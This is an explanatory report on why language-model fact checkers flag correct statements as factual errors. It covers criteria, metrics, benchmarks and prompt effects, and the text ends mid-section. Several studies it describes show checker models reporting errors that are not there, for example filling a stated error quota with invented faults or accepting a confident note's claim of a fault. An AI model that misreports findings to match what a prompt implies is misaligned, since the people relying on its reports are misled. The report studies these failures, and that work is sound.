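# Why language models flag correct statements as factual errors

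## What a factual error flag is, and when it is false

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that sometimes contains false or invented statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Nobody can read everything the models produce, so developers and researchers use other language models to do some of the checking. A checker is a language model, or a system that contains one, that looks for factual errors in a summary or answer written by another model. A flag is a checker's report that a statement is a factual error.

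Many flags mark correct statements as errors. Sometimes the checker has misread something or applied a stricter test than its user intended. In other cases, the flag is right and the person who judged it a mistake is wrong. Telling these cases apart requires a definition of a factual error, and researchers use two that conflict.

### From text to flag

In the simplest setting, the checker compares a text with a source document. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) give an example about the Apollo 11 mission in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*. According to the source, Neil Armstrong was 38, Buzz Aldrin was 39, and they landed on the Moon four days after launching on July 16, 1969. The text being checked is a summary that gives both men's ages as 39 and the landing date as July 16. A good checker returns two flags, one for Armstrong's age and one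 for the landing date.

In other settings, the checker has no such document. It may get a question, a model's answer and a reference answer (the short correct answer from a question-answering dataset). Or it may get only the text, and must look for evidence or rely on what it learned in training.

Checkers of long texts commonly work in three steps, which *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls decompose, retrieve and verify. Decomposing means splitting the text into atomic claims, short statements that carry one fact each. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) justifies this step by showing that the ChatGPT sentences it studied held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. Flagging such a sentence as a whole also flags its true parts.

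Retrieving means finding passages that bear on a claim, in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or on the open web. This can be difficult. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) use the invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. A checker needs three passages to confirm it: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The only content word that the passage about Alder shares with the claim is "France", so a search using the claim's words may well miss it.

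Verifying means reading the passages and giving a verdict, usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Some checkers return little else, but the one that Pavlíček and colleagues built also returns its assessment of each passage, the passages it cites, the share of the claim that the evidence covers, and a written justification. Ordinary program code then checks the reply. For instance, it accepts a verdict of "supported" only if the model rated at least one passage as supporting the claim with a confidence of 0.6 or more. The verdict that a user sees can therefore differ from the one that the model gave.

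Flags also differ in form. A checker can mark a name, a stretch of words or an atomic claim, or it can describe the error in a sentence. Peisakhovsky and colleagues prefer the description. In the source text of one of their examples, police investigate the company Philips and let it carry on trading, but the summary has them order Amazon to cease operations. A flag on the claim "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations" is right, but it doesn't show whether the error is in the company, the authority or the order. A stated reason makes it much easier to judge later whether a flag was justified.

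### When a verdict counts as a flag

A verdict of "refuted" is plainly a flag. "Not enough information" is less clear, and practice varies. Wang and colleagues merge the verdicts into "supported" and "not supported" for scoring, which puts a claim without evidence in the same class as a claim that the evidence contradicts. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a false claim about Labor Day that their model correctly judged to be refuted in its written reasoning but marked as "supported" in the verdict field. The program's rules detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which would count as a correct flag under merged labels even though the evidence refuted the claim.

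Other researchers strictly separate contradicted claims from unsupported ones. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that writes out and checks a language model's encyclopedic knowledge, reserves "refuted" for claims that the evidence contradicts, as when a claim gives a founding date of 1850 and the evidence gives 1920. If the evidence does not mention the matter, the verdict must be "insufficient". The project's stated reason is that a checker without this rule confuses missing evidence with contrary evidence and overcounts false claims. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the opposite convention in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, where a claim counts as REFUTE if a search finds no support for it. They report that, as a result, checkers with only one abstract, or with five retrieved ones, gave too many REFUTE verdicts.

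The same label can mean "this is false" in one system and "no evidence was found for this" in another. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) distinguishes whether a claim is true from whether the available evidence is enough to decide.

### Faithfulness and factual correctness

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) illustrates the conflict with Sherlock Holmes. A model receives a passage that places Holmes at 221B Baker Street in London. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general questions might accept it because it is true.

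The summary researcher is applying faithfulness, which requires every claim to have support in the source or reference. The other is applying factual correctness, which requires that no claim be false, whether or not the source mentions it. Min and colleagues chose faithfulness because they think truthfulness should depend on a source that users trust. They check whether Wikipedia supports a claim, not whether it is true everywhere. In their data, the statement that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities counts as not supported because his Wikipedia page doesn't mention it, though it may be true.

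Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write both criteria as formulas. They start from an answer *a* that a model gave to a question, and the set *R* of reference answers. The answer breaks down into separate claims, each written *c*. The notation $R \models c$ means that the reference gives sufficient evidence for the claim. This relation is entailment: a reader of one text can conclude that another statement is true. $R \models \neg c$ means that the reference contradicts the claim. Faithfulness is then

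$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R)=\mathbf{1}\left[\exists c\in \text{claims}(a): R\not\models c\right]$$

The bold 1 equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it does not, and a score of 1 marks the answer as a hallucination. In words, an answer fails if it contains at least one claim that the reference does not support. Factual correctness is

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R)=\mathbf{1}\left[\exists c\in \text{claims}(a): R\models\neg c \;\lor\; \left(\text{verifiable}(c)\land\neg\text{true}(c)\right)\right]$$

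Here an answer fails if it contains at least one claim that the reference contradicts, or at least one specific, verifiable claim that is untrue. Verifiable claims are those about names, dates, numbers and similar details. A claim counts as true if a human annotator judged it correct, using Wikipedia or a web search when the reference did not settle it.

The most important distinction is between a statement the reference does not support ($R\not\models c$) and one it contradicts ($R\models\neg c$). A one-word reference answer leaves nearly every statement unsupported but contradicts very few.

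Four kinds of answer show what follows. Take the question "What is the capital of France?" with the reference answer "Paris".

| Answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0 | 0 | The reference supports the only claim. |
| "Paris, founded in 1887" | 1 | 1 | The date has no support in the reference, and it is false. |
| "Lyon" | 1 | 1 | The reference contradicts it. |
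| "Paris, which lies on the Seine" | 1 | 0 | The river has no support in the reference, but it is true. |

Only the answer about the Seine separates the criteria. Its extra detail is a true addition: a correct detail that the reference neither states nor implies. (Valjakka and colleagues' own example is "Paris, the capital of France", which is rather weak, since the added words only repeat the question.)

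A false positive is a flag on a statement that is not an error under the stated criterion, so false positives can't be counted until a criterion is stated. For example, a flag on a true addition is correct under faithfulness but false under factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues ran checkers under both criteria on 900 answers, and they describe the false positives in that experiment as errors relative to factual correctness, not in any absolute sense.

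Which of the two criteria is right depends on what the reader needs. A doctor who reads a summary of a patient's records needs to know what is in those records, so a sentence that the summarizer added from general medical knowledge is a fault even if it is true. Someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of France has no reason to object if the answer adds that Paris is on the Seine.

The formulas have some limitations. An addition too vague to check, such as "Paris, a lovely city", also fails faithfulness and passes factual correctness. More seriously, factual correctness as Valjakka and colleagues define it assumes that the reference is right, so it tests truth only so far as the reference contains no errors. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and a model that answers "Paris". With that document as *R*, the answer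 scores 1 under both formulas, although it is true.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Much of the literature uses older terms for these cases. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles and counted a summary as hallucinated if the article did not support every part of it. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article. For example, one system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" when the article presented Khan as a candidate's main rival. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the article. For example, one summary correctly dated the London mayoral election to 2016, a date the article did not mention. Maynez and colleagues call cases like this factual hallucinations, a term that includes what this report calls true additions.

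They also do not count paraphrases, or information that a reader can infer from the document, as hallucination. A checker that flags a reworded sentence, or a fact that follows from the source without appearing in it, is therefore wrong even under faithfulness, the stricter criterion that could justify the flag in the Seine example.

How often an extrinsic detail is false depends on who wrote it. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations from the summarization systems of 2020 were erroneous. A checker that flagged every unsupported detail in those summaries would seldom have been wrong on the facts. But the annotators also found extrinsic hallucinations in 73.1% of the summaries that BBC journalists had written. The journalists knew things that the body of the article left out, and Maynez and colleagues presumed their summaries to be factual, so the same checker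 would mostly have flagged true statements there.

Later authors defined these terms differently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* by Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, as when a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 and the source gives 2019. A hallucination is extrinsic if the source can neither support nor contradict it, and the survey notes that these are not always wrong. In the symbols above, intrinsic means $R\models\neg c$, and extrinsic means $R\not\models c$ together with $R\not\models\neg c$, so neither definition depends on whether $c$ is true.

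Bang and colleagues define an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data, and they treat factuality as a separate problem. By this definition, a model whose training ended in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it says Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics, even after the Paris games. Rates of "extrinsic hallucination" reported in two papers may therefore measure different things.

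### Counting false flags

Once the criterion is fixed, people use it to judge which statements are errors. Researchers score a checker by comparing its flags with these human verdicts, called gold labels, which they treat as correct. The comparison has four possible outcomes, where "positive" means that the checker raised a flag. A true positive is a flag on a real error, and a false positive is a flag on a correct statement. A false negative is an error that the checker did not flag, and a true negative is a correct statement that it did not flag.

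Three rates follow, with TP, FP, FN and TN for the four counts. The definitions are the standard ones, as in Google's machine learning course:

- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that fall on real errors.
- Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of real errors that the checker flags.
- The false positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), the share of correct statements that the checker flags.

Suppose a checker reads 200 statements and flags 48 of them. Forty statements are false and unsupported by the source, and the checker flags 32 of these. Another 12 are true but unsupported, and it flags 10. The remaining 148 are true and supported, and it flags 6. The 40 false statements are errors whether the criterion is truth or support in the source.

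| | Factual correctness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 32 | 42 |
| False positives | 16 | 6 |
| False negatives | 8 | 10 |
| True negatives | 144 | 142 |
| Precision | 67% | 88% |
| Recall | 80% | 81% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 4% |

Both columns contain the same 48 flags. Ten that count as false under the first criterion count as true under the second, so the checker's precision rises by about 20 points with no change in its behaviour.

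Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both get worse as false flags increase. Under factual correctness, this checker flags one correct statement in ten, and a third of its flags are false. The first figure is a share of all correct statements, and the second is a share of all flags. The gap between them widens as real errors become rarer. The term "factual precision" can add to the confusion, because Min and colleagues use it for the share of a text's atomic claims that the source supports. Their figure of 58% for ChatGPT measures the accuracy of the biographies it wrote, not how often a checker's flags are right.

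## The main kinds of false flag, shown on one example

Precision measures how many of a checker's flags are false, but finding out what went wrong in each case requires reading the false flags one at a time. Peisakhovsky and colleagues did this for four large models from 2024 and sorted the false flags into five kinds.

### The FINAL benchmark

The FINAL benchmark (Factual Inconsistencies Localization) contains 1,405 pairs of a document and a summary. Each summary is judged on whether it is faithful to its document: 1,121 contain at least one error and 284 contain none. The pairs come from an older dataset whose labels the researchers corrected by hand. The corrected set has 2,131 errors, each with a short description.

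GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B each read the documents and summaries and described in free text any errors they found. Descriptions of the same error seldom use the same words, so the researchers used GPT-4o as a judge to match each reported error with the gold descriptions. Two descriptions matched if they identified the same fact in the summary as wrong, even if they gave different reasons. Human annotators repeated the matching for 140 pairs. The judge had 95% precision and 92% recall against their matches, so its mistakes can explain only a small part of the results below.

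One of the paper's examples shows how the scoring works. In the summary, police in Peru clash with squatters at a gold mine in the north of the country. The document does not support the country, the mineral or the northern location, so the summary contains three errors. The checker flags the mineral and the location. It also flags the summary for leaving out the death of a police officer, which is not one of the three errors. Two of its three flags are correct, so precision is 67%, and it finds two of the three errors, so recall is also 67%.

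If a model flags the same error twice, the second flag counts as false and lowers the model's precision. Some of the "false" flags counted in the following figures are therefore repeats of correct ones.

| Model | Precision, plain prompt | Recall, plain prompt | Precision, step by step | Recall, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% | 35% | 68% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 26% | 66% | 67% |
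| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46% | 49% | 62% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50% | 53% | 59% | 54% |

When the step-by-step prompt told the models to reason before listing any errors, about a third of the flags from GPT-4o and Claude were false, as were about four in ten of those from Gemini and Llama. Reasoning first led Claude to find far more errors but lowered its precision by 12 points, while Gemini and Llama became more precise and found slightly more errors.

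### Five kinds of false flag

Peisakhovsky and colleagues then read 100 false positives from each model, after checking that the judge had not caused them. They illustrate the five kinds with a short text about the Hayabusa2 mission. In the document, a Japanese spacecraft lands on an asteroid and collects samples. In the next sentence, the Hayabusa2 probe touches down, fires a projectile to gather material and later returns the samples to Earth. Scientists hope to learn about the origins of the solar system, and people hail the mission as a major achievement. In the summary, Hayabusa2 is a spacecraft from Japan that landed on an asteroid and gathered samples, which it "has returned" to Earth for research into the solar system.

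The summary contains no error. Each of the following flags is false.

| Kind | What the flag alleges | Why it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked information | The document never mentions the samples' return to Earth. | The second sentence of the document reports it. |
| Missed deduction | The document does not identify Hayabusa2 as Japanese. | The "Japanese spacecraft" and the "Hayabusa2 probe" are plainly the same craft. |
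| Omission | The summary leaves out that the mission was a major achievement. | Everything that the summary does include has support. |
| Overly literal reading | The summary has "spacecraft" where the document has "probe". | Both words describe Hayabusa2 correctly. |
| Invented error | "Has returned" implies a recent landing, but the document gives no date. | The summary makes no claim about how recent the landing was. |

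Missed deductions and omissions were the most common kinds. In the missed deduction, the model flagged the statement because the document had no explicit statement that the two names refer to one craft. Entailment doesn't require one, and a reader would infer that the craft is the same because otherwise the document would contain an unexplained second landing.

Which deductions count depends on what outside knowledge the reader may use. In one worked example in the FINAL prompts, the summary says that a fatal house fire in Forest Gate happened in east London. The gold annotation treats "east London" as an error because the document does not mention it, although a reader who knows where Forest Gate is could deduce it. FINAL accepts deductions from the text alone, so a flag on "east London" is correct there, but it would be false under a rule that allowed common geographical knowledge.

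Models also flag summaries for leaving out facts. An omission flag is always wrong under both faithfulness and factual correctness, because these criteria apply only to claims the text makes. The prompts covered only facts in the summary, and several included an explicit instruction to ignore omissions. Peisakhovsky and colleagues take the omission flags as a sign that the models follow instructions imperfectly.

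Models probably flag omissions because checking faithfulness resembles two more familiar tasks in which missing details matter: listing the differences between two texts and judging whether a summary is good. Faithfulness concerns only what the summary contains, so a model that lists differences in both directions will flag omissions along with real errors. An omission can still mislead without any unsupported claim, as when a summary reports a man's arrest but not his release the next day. That fault needs a separate check and label, because a user who sees it reported as a factual error will look for a false sentence and not find one.

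With the invented error, the model read a claim into the tense of a verb and then flagged its own reading as unsupported. Models that check code make a related mistake. In *Hallucination Inspector*, Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to find made-up names, such as functions that don't exist, in code that two smaller models had rewritten for a newer Android programming interface. Across 51 rewriting tasks, GPT-5-mini raised 8 false flags on one model's code (67% precision) and 10 on the other's (50%). The sample is small and the scoring was strict, since a flag counted as correct only if its explanation was also right. Still, official documentation settles whether a name exists, so these false flags aren't a matter of opinion.

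### The errors that the models missed

FINAL also produced an opposite result. For each of four models, Peisakhovsky and colleagues read 150 errors that the model had failed to flag. In every sample, the largest group was true additions, details that are correct but missing from the document, which count as errors in this benchmark. For GPT-4o, they made up 102 of the 150, while 17 were details that were both unsupported and false. In the Hayabusa2 example, a summary might correctly name the asteroid as Ryugu when the document mentions only "an asteroid".

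The remaining missed errors distorted something in the document. In one version of the summary, the spacecraft is about to return the samples, although it has already done so. Another version describes the research as groundbreaking, but the document uses that word for the mission.

The count of 102 may simply reflect that true additions are the most common errors in the dataset, so it does not show on its own that they are especially hard to notice. But the researchers suspected that the models missed these details because they matched what the models had learned in training, and tested this on GPT-4o in two steps.

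They first tested whether GPT-4o had learned the facts. For each missed detail, annotators wrote a question that the detail answers. For example, if a summary adds the date of Neil Armstrong's moonwalk, the question is when the moonwalk took place and the proposed answer is July 20, 1969. GPT-4o then chose between "correct" and "incorrect". The researchers ran each question ten times with each ordering of the two options, and averaged the probability that the model gave to "correct". For true additions, most averages were close to 1, so GPT-4o had generally learned them.

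Next, annotators replaced each true addition with a similar but false detail, such as another British city in place of London. The document still supported neither version. GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the altered details, although it had missed all of the originals. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because the researchers had picked only details that the model missed on its first attempt, and a second attempt on the same text would have caught a few. Chance is unlikely to account for most of the rise.

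So GPT-4o was partly checking the summaries against its own knowledge, even though the prompt was only about the document. This makes it miss errors when the standard is faithfulness to the document, but someone who wants factual correctness would not want it to flag the Ryugu detail. That benefit depends on the model having learned the fact, and it may be unable to distinguish a true detail it hasn't learned from an invented one.

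Newer models also wrongly accept claims that lack evidence more often than claims that the evidence refutes. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested seven models on legal claims. GLM-4.7 wrongly accepted 1.18% of the refuted claims and 9.55% of those for which there was no evidence. The other models showed the same pattern. These figures don't separate true claims from false ones, so we can't tell from them whether the models' own knowledge is the cause.

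### How the request causes false flags

The wording of the request changes what a checker flags. Peisakhovsky and colleagues ran the step-by-step prompt with and without a sentence saying that the summary contains errors. This sentence was always true, because they used the gold labels to select only summaries with errors.

| Model | Precision | Recall | False flags per 100 real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
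| GPT-4o | 77% → 70% | 51% → 55% | 15 → 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% → 75% | 67% → 67% | 22 → 22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72% → 64% | 54% → 54% | 21 → 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 65% → 58% | 54% → 55% | 29 → 40 |

The last column follows from the other two. For every 100 real errors, a checker with precision $P$ and recall $R$ raises $100R$ correct flags and $100R(1-P)/P$ false ones.

The researchers describe the effect as higher recall with lower precision, but the table shows that the hint added more false flags than correct ones. GPT-4o added about two false flags for each extra error it found. For every 100 real errors, Gemini and Llama added around ten false flags and found at most one more error. The hint had no effect on Claude. The hint in this test was true, but someone who pastes a correct text into a chatbot and asks it to find the mistakes is giving a false hint, and every flag it returns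 will be false.

Results on newer models are mixed. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) tested several hints on six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models looked for grammatical errors in 123 passages by learners of English, each containing three to seven errors. Telling the models that a passage contained errors made little difference. GPT-5.4 reported 0.6 more errors per passage, and the counts from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not change significantly.

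Stating a number had a much larger effect. Yang gave each model one prompt that overstated the true number of errors by two and another that understated it by two. Between these prompts, the number of errors that the GPT and Claude models reported shifted by 3.3 to 3.7, out of a possible four. The two Gemini models shifted by about 0.2 or less. Even the overstated number made GPT-5.4 report fewer errors, because without any hint it reported 7.3 more per passage than the human annotator had marked.

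One of Yang's cases shows a model filling a quota. GPT-4o found one valid error in a passage where the annotator had marked four. When the prompt stated that there were six, it reported the same error plus five more, none of which matched the annotator's other three. Four of the five concerned spaces before punctuation marks. Yang describes these spaces as nonexistent, but the text that the models received may have contained them, since Claude Haiku 4.5 also flagged spacing around punctuation in a different passage, with no number in the prompt.

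*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found a stronger effect in AI judges that inspect the work of other AI agents. A note asserting a particular fault moved the verdicts far more than a note asking the judge to check for that fault. The effect grew as the wording became more certain, from "might" to "definitely", and was larger when the note cited a domain expert than when it cited an earlier AI judge. On four of the five datasets, notes asserting failure overturned more correct verdicts than matching notes asserting success. This need not conflict with Yang's result, because Yang's models already reported two or more errors per passage on average without a hint. Saying that errors existed therefore added little information, while a confident claim about a specific fault gives a judge a new claim to accept.

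More demanding instructions can also increase false flags. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) compared prompts for checking whether a legal citation supports the statement it accompanies. A prompt that tied the check to the cited page raised recall, but also raised the false positive rate by 1.0 to 24.7 percentage points. Even with reasoning effort set to high, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 13.1% of the good citations in one dataset and 14.4% in the other.

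In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), models looked for errors in scientific papers, and a panel decided which of their flags on 15 clean papers per field were clearly false. On astrophysics papers, a structured prompt cut the false share of GPT-5.5's flags from 8.7% to 3.4% but raised Claude Opus 4.7's from 1.0% to 5.2%. On machine learning papers, the structured prompt raised the false share for every provider. GPT-5.5's false flags there fell from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the false share rose. The subject of a flag mattered more than the prompt. Across the leading systems, the panel rejected 3% of flags on general issues, but 30% of mathematical flags on astrophysics papers and 67% of those on machine learning papers.

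### A bias towards "False"

Some false flags may come from the form of the answer. Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, turned yes-or-no questions that came with a passage of text into pairs of statements, one giving the right answer and the other the wrong one. Judging either statement takes the same knowledge, so an unbiased model should make about as many mistakes on the true statements as on the false ones.

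The three models that Song and colleagues tested did not. Excluding replies of "unknown", Mistral 7B rejected 57% of the true statements and accepted 27% of the false ones. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, rejected 47% and accepted 22%, and GPT-4 rejected 26% and accepted 18%. The researchers call the rejection of a true statement a false negative, because "True" is their positive answer, but in a checker it is a false flag.

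In one example, the question is whether quartz could be useful to humans if plants died off and there was no oxygen. ChatGPT answered "False" both to the statement that the answer is no and to the statement that the answer is yes. It justified the first reply by saying that quartz could be useful in various ways, and the second by saying that quartz served no function that humans need to survive. The bias was also stronger on questions that a model got wrong without the passage. A checker may therefore be more likely to reject a true statement when the source conflicts with what the model learned in training.

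In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, the same researchers (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) later traced part of the bias to the word "No". They tested four models on seven datasets, asking each question both as a yes-or-no question and as a choice between two options with the same meanings. On questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge, the yes-or-no form produced the stronger lean towards the negative answer in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Step-by-step reasoning tended to make the bias worse.

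Letting models reply "unanswerable" usually reduced this tendency to answer "no" wrongly. On questions that GPT-4o lacked the knowledge to answer and whose correct answer was "yes", the option changed 62% of its wrong "no" answers to "unanswerable", but only 34% of its right "yes" answers. In many of the wrong answers, GPT-4o had apparently said "no" because it didn't know, much as a model can label a claim "refuted" when the right label is "not enough information".

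*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models leaned towards answering "no" regardless of what the word implied in context. If that is right, a checker asked "Is this statement correct?" will tend to produce false flags, while one asked "Does this text contain errors?" will tend to miss real errors.

FINAL gives a reason not to overrate this bias. One of its prompts asked a yes-or-no question, whether a summary was consistent with its document, so answering "no" flagged the summary. All four models flagged fewer summaries with this prompt than when they had to list the errors, with higher precision and lower recall. Asking for a list therefore had a stronger effect than any tendency to answer "no". Song and colleagues tested no model released after 2024, so their figures can't represent the models of late 2026.

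### Differences between judges

Recent models given the same prompt still differ widely in how much they flag. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five models judge whether each of 400 replies contained an invented or unsupported claim. The replies came from two small models trained to coach dental hygiene students.

| Judge | Replies flagged | Flagged by no other judge | Share of flags that another judge confirmed |
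|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 121 | 39 | 68% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74 | 15 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69 | 8 | 88% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 51 | 2 | 96% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 16 | 3 | 81% |

No dental expert has graded the replies, so the 39 lone flags from GPT-6.1 Sol are not known to be false positives. DeShong and colleagues call them uncorroborated and leave open whether GPT-6.1 Sol flagged too much or caught errors that the others missed. The strictest judge on any panel will tend to have the most lone flags because the others flag less. Agreement doesn't prove a flag right either, since several models can apply the same wrong standard. A judge that flags too little can still have a high confirmation rate. Other judges confirmed 81% of Granite's flags, yet Granite passed 79 replies that at least two of them had flagged.

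## True details that the reference does not mention

A judge can raise far more flags than the others on its panel just by treating every detail missing from the reference as an error. In one example from Valjakka and colleagues, the question was to name J. D. Salinger's most famous novel, and the reference answer was "The Catcher in the Rye". A small model gave that title, then added that the book came out in 1951 and follows Holden Caulfield, a teenager just expelled from prep school. GPT-5-mini flagged this answer as a hallucination but accepted it when the researchers cut it down to its core.

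### How "not mentioned" becomes "wrong"

The flag followed from the instructions. The prompt defined a hallucination as any claim "not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer", made the reference the ground truth and ruled out outside knowledge. The reference was a five-word title that did not mention 1951, so the date counted as unsupported. The prompt allowed only two labels, 0 and 1, so an unsupported date got the same label as a wrong title.

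People can easily mistake such a label for a judgment about truth, because statements that are unfaithful to the reference and statements that are factually wrong are both called "hallucinations" and both labeled 1.

The same mistake can affect published research. Valjakka and colleagues list several methods for detecting hallucinations whose inventors tested them against automatic labels of this kind. Some of those labels counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference, exceeded 0.3 or 0.5. A long, correct answer scores very low on ROUGE-L when the reference is one word. In Valjakka and colleagues' own data, the cut-off that best matched human judgement was between 0.03 and 0.07.

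### The same answers under two prompts

To measure the effect, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from three datasets: TriviaQA (general trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite a common misconception). Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered every question, giving 900 answers. A human annotator labelled 499 of the answers factually correct and found errors in the other 401.

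A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{A-C}{1-C}$$

in which $A$ is the share of answers that both annotators labelled the same way (271 out of 300) and $C$ is the share on which chance alone would make them agree, about one half in this case. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The annotators reached 0.808, which is high for a task of this kind.

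Seven judge models then labelled the 900 answers, once with the faithfulness prompt described above and once with a correctness prompt. Under the correctness prompt, a claim was a hallucination if it contradicted the reference, contradicted the rest of the answer, or was false in a specific detail. The prompt included a warning that a claim does not contradict the reference just because it is absent from it, and a short tree of yes-or-no questions for the judge to work through.

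With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 110 of Llama's answers, 127 of Gemma's and 144 of Mistral's. It flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers in total, including all but three of the correct ones. With the correctness prompt, its false flags fell to 20, 16 and 40. Claude Opus 4.7's false flags changed much less, from 27, 29 and 28 to 17, 13 and 24. The table adds up the counts for all three answering models.

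| Judge | False flags on 499 correct answers: faithfulness → correctness prompt | Missed errors among 401 wrong answers: faithfulness → correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |

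The first column doesn't establish that Claude Opus 4.7 is the better judge. The faithfulness prompt told every judge to reject unsupported claims and ignore its own knowledge, and GPT-5.4 did roughly that. Claude must have applied "not supported" loosely or used its own knowledge anyway, but the experiment doesn't show which. Without a second set of human labels for faithfulness, it also can't show which judge applied that criterion better. Someone who wanted strict faithfulness might well prefer GPT-5.4.

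The second column shows that the correctness prompt can lead judges to miss more errors. A judge that rejects everything unsupported will catch a false date without recognizing it as false, but under the correctness prompt it has to recognize the error. The tradeoff was very good for GPT-5.4, which made 305 fewer false flags and missed 43 more errors. It was poor for Llama-3-8B, which missed 260 of the 401 wrong answers under this prompt. All seven judges had passed a check on six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition, so Llama could follow the rule when the answer was easy but failed to apply it to longer, messier answers.

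Some of the false flags that remain under the correctness prompt may be due to annotator errors. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 and Claude disagreed with the first annotator on 14% and 12% of the answers, while the second annotator disagreed with the first on 10% of the smaller sample. The three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A longer answer contains more details, and either the judge or the human can be wrong about each one.

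### Separating the criterion from the length of the prompt

The correctness prompt was also much longer and more structured than the faithfulness prompt, so the improvement could have come from the extra guidance. Valjakka and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini by writing a long faithfulness prompt with the same tree-of-questions format and a correctness prompt of only a few lines. The short prompt included the sentence "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true."

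| Criterion | Format | False positive rate | Kappa with the human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Short | 53% | 0.41 |
| Faithfulness | Long | 64% | 0.31 |
| Factual correctness | Short | 12% | 0.71 |
| Factual correctness | Long | 11% | 0.74 |

The criterion accounts for nearly all of the difference. Better instructions for the wrong criterion made GPT-5-mini's results worse, presumably because it applied that criterion more thoroughly. An even longer correctness prompt, with rules for unusual cases, did not consistently improve on the first one for any judge.

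The test doesn't separate the effect of the new definition from the effect of allowing outside knowledge, because both faithfulness prompts forbade outside knowledge and neither correctness prompt did. The two can hardly be separated in practice, since a judge needs some outside knowledge to decide whether a date the reference doesn't mention is true.

Natural language inference models, an older kind of checker, apply faithfulness with no leeway. They take two texts and estimate the probability that the first entails the second. The researchers gave one such model, with 11 billion parameters, the reference as the first text and the answer as the second, and counted an answer as a hallucination if the probability was below 0.5. The model flagged 468 of the 499 correct answers and missed only 6 of the wrong ones. True additions can't explain all of those false flags. The reference "Melbourne"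 doesn't entail even the plain statement that the River Yarra flows through Melbourne, because the rest of the statement comes from the question. Lowering the cut-off to 0.01 reduced the false flags to 187, but the model then missed 120 errors.

### Removing the added details

The prompt comparison shows that the criterion matters, but not that the additions themselves cause the flags. To test whether they do, Valjakka and colleagues took the 140 answers that both annotators had judged correct and had GPT-5.6 Sol cut each one down to its core answer. The model could only delete words, not add, change or reorder them. People then checked that the core answer had survived, and the researchers dropped two cases where it had not. The average answer shrank from 48 words to 16.

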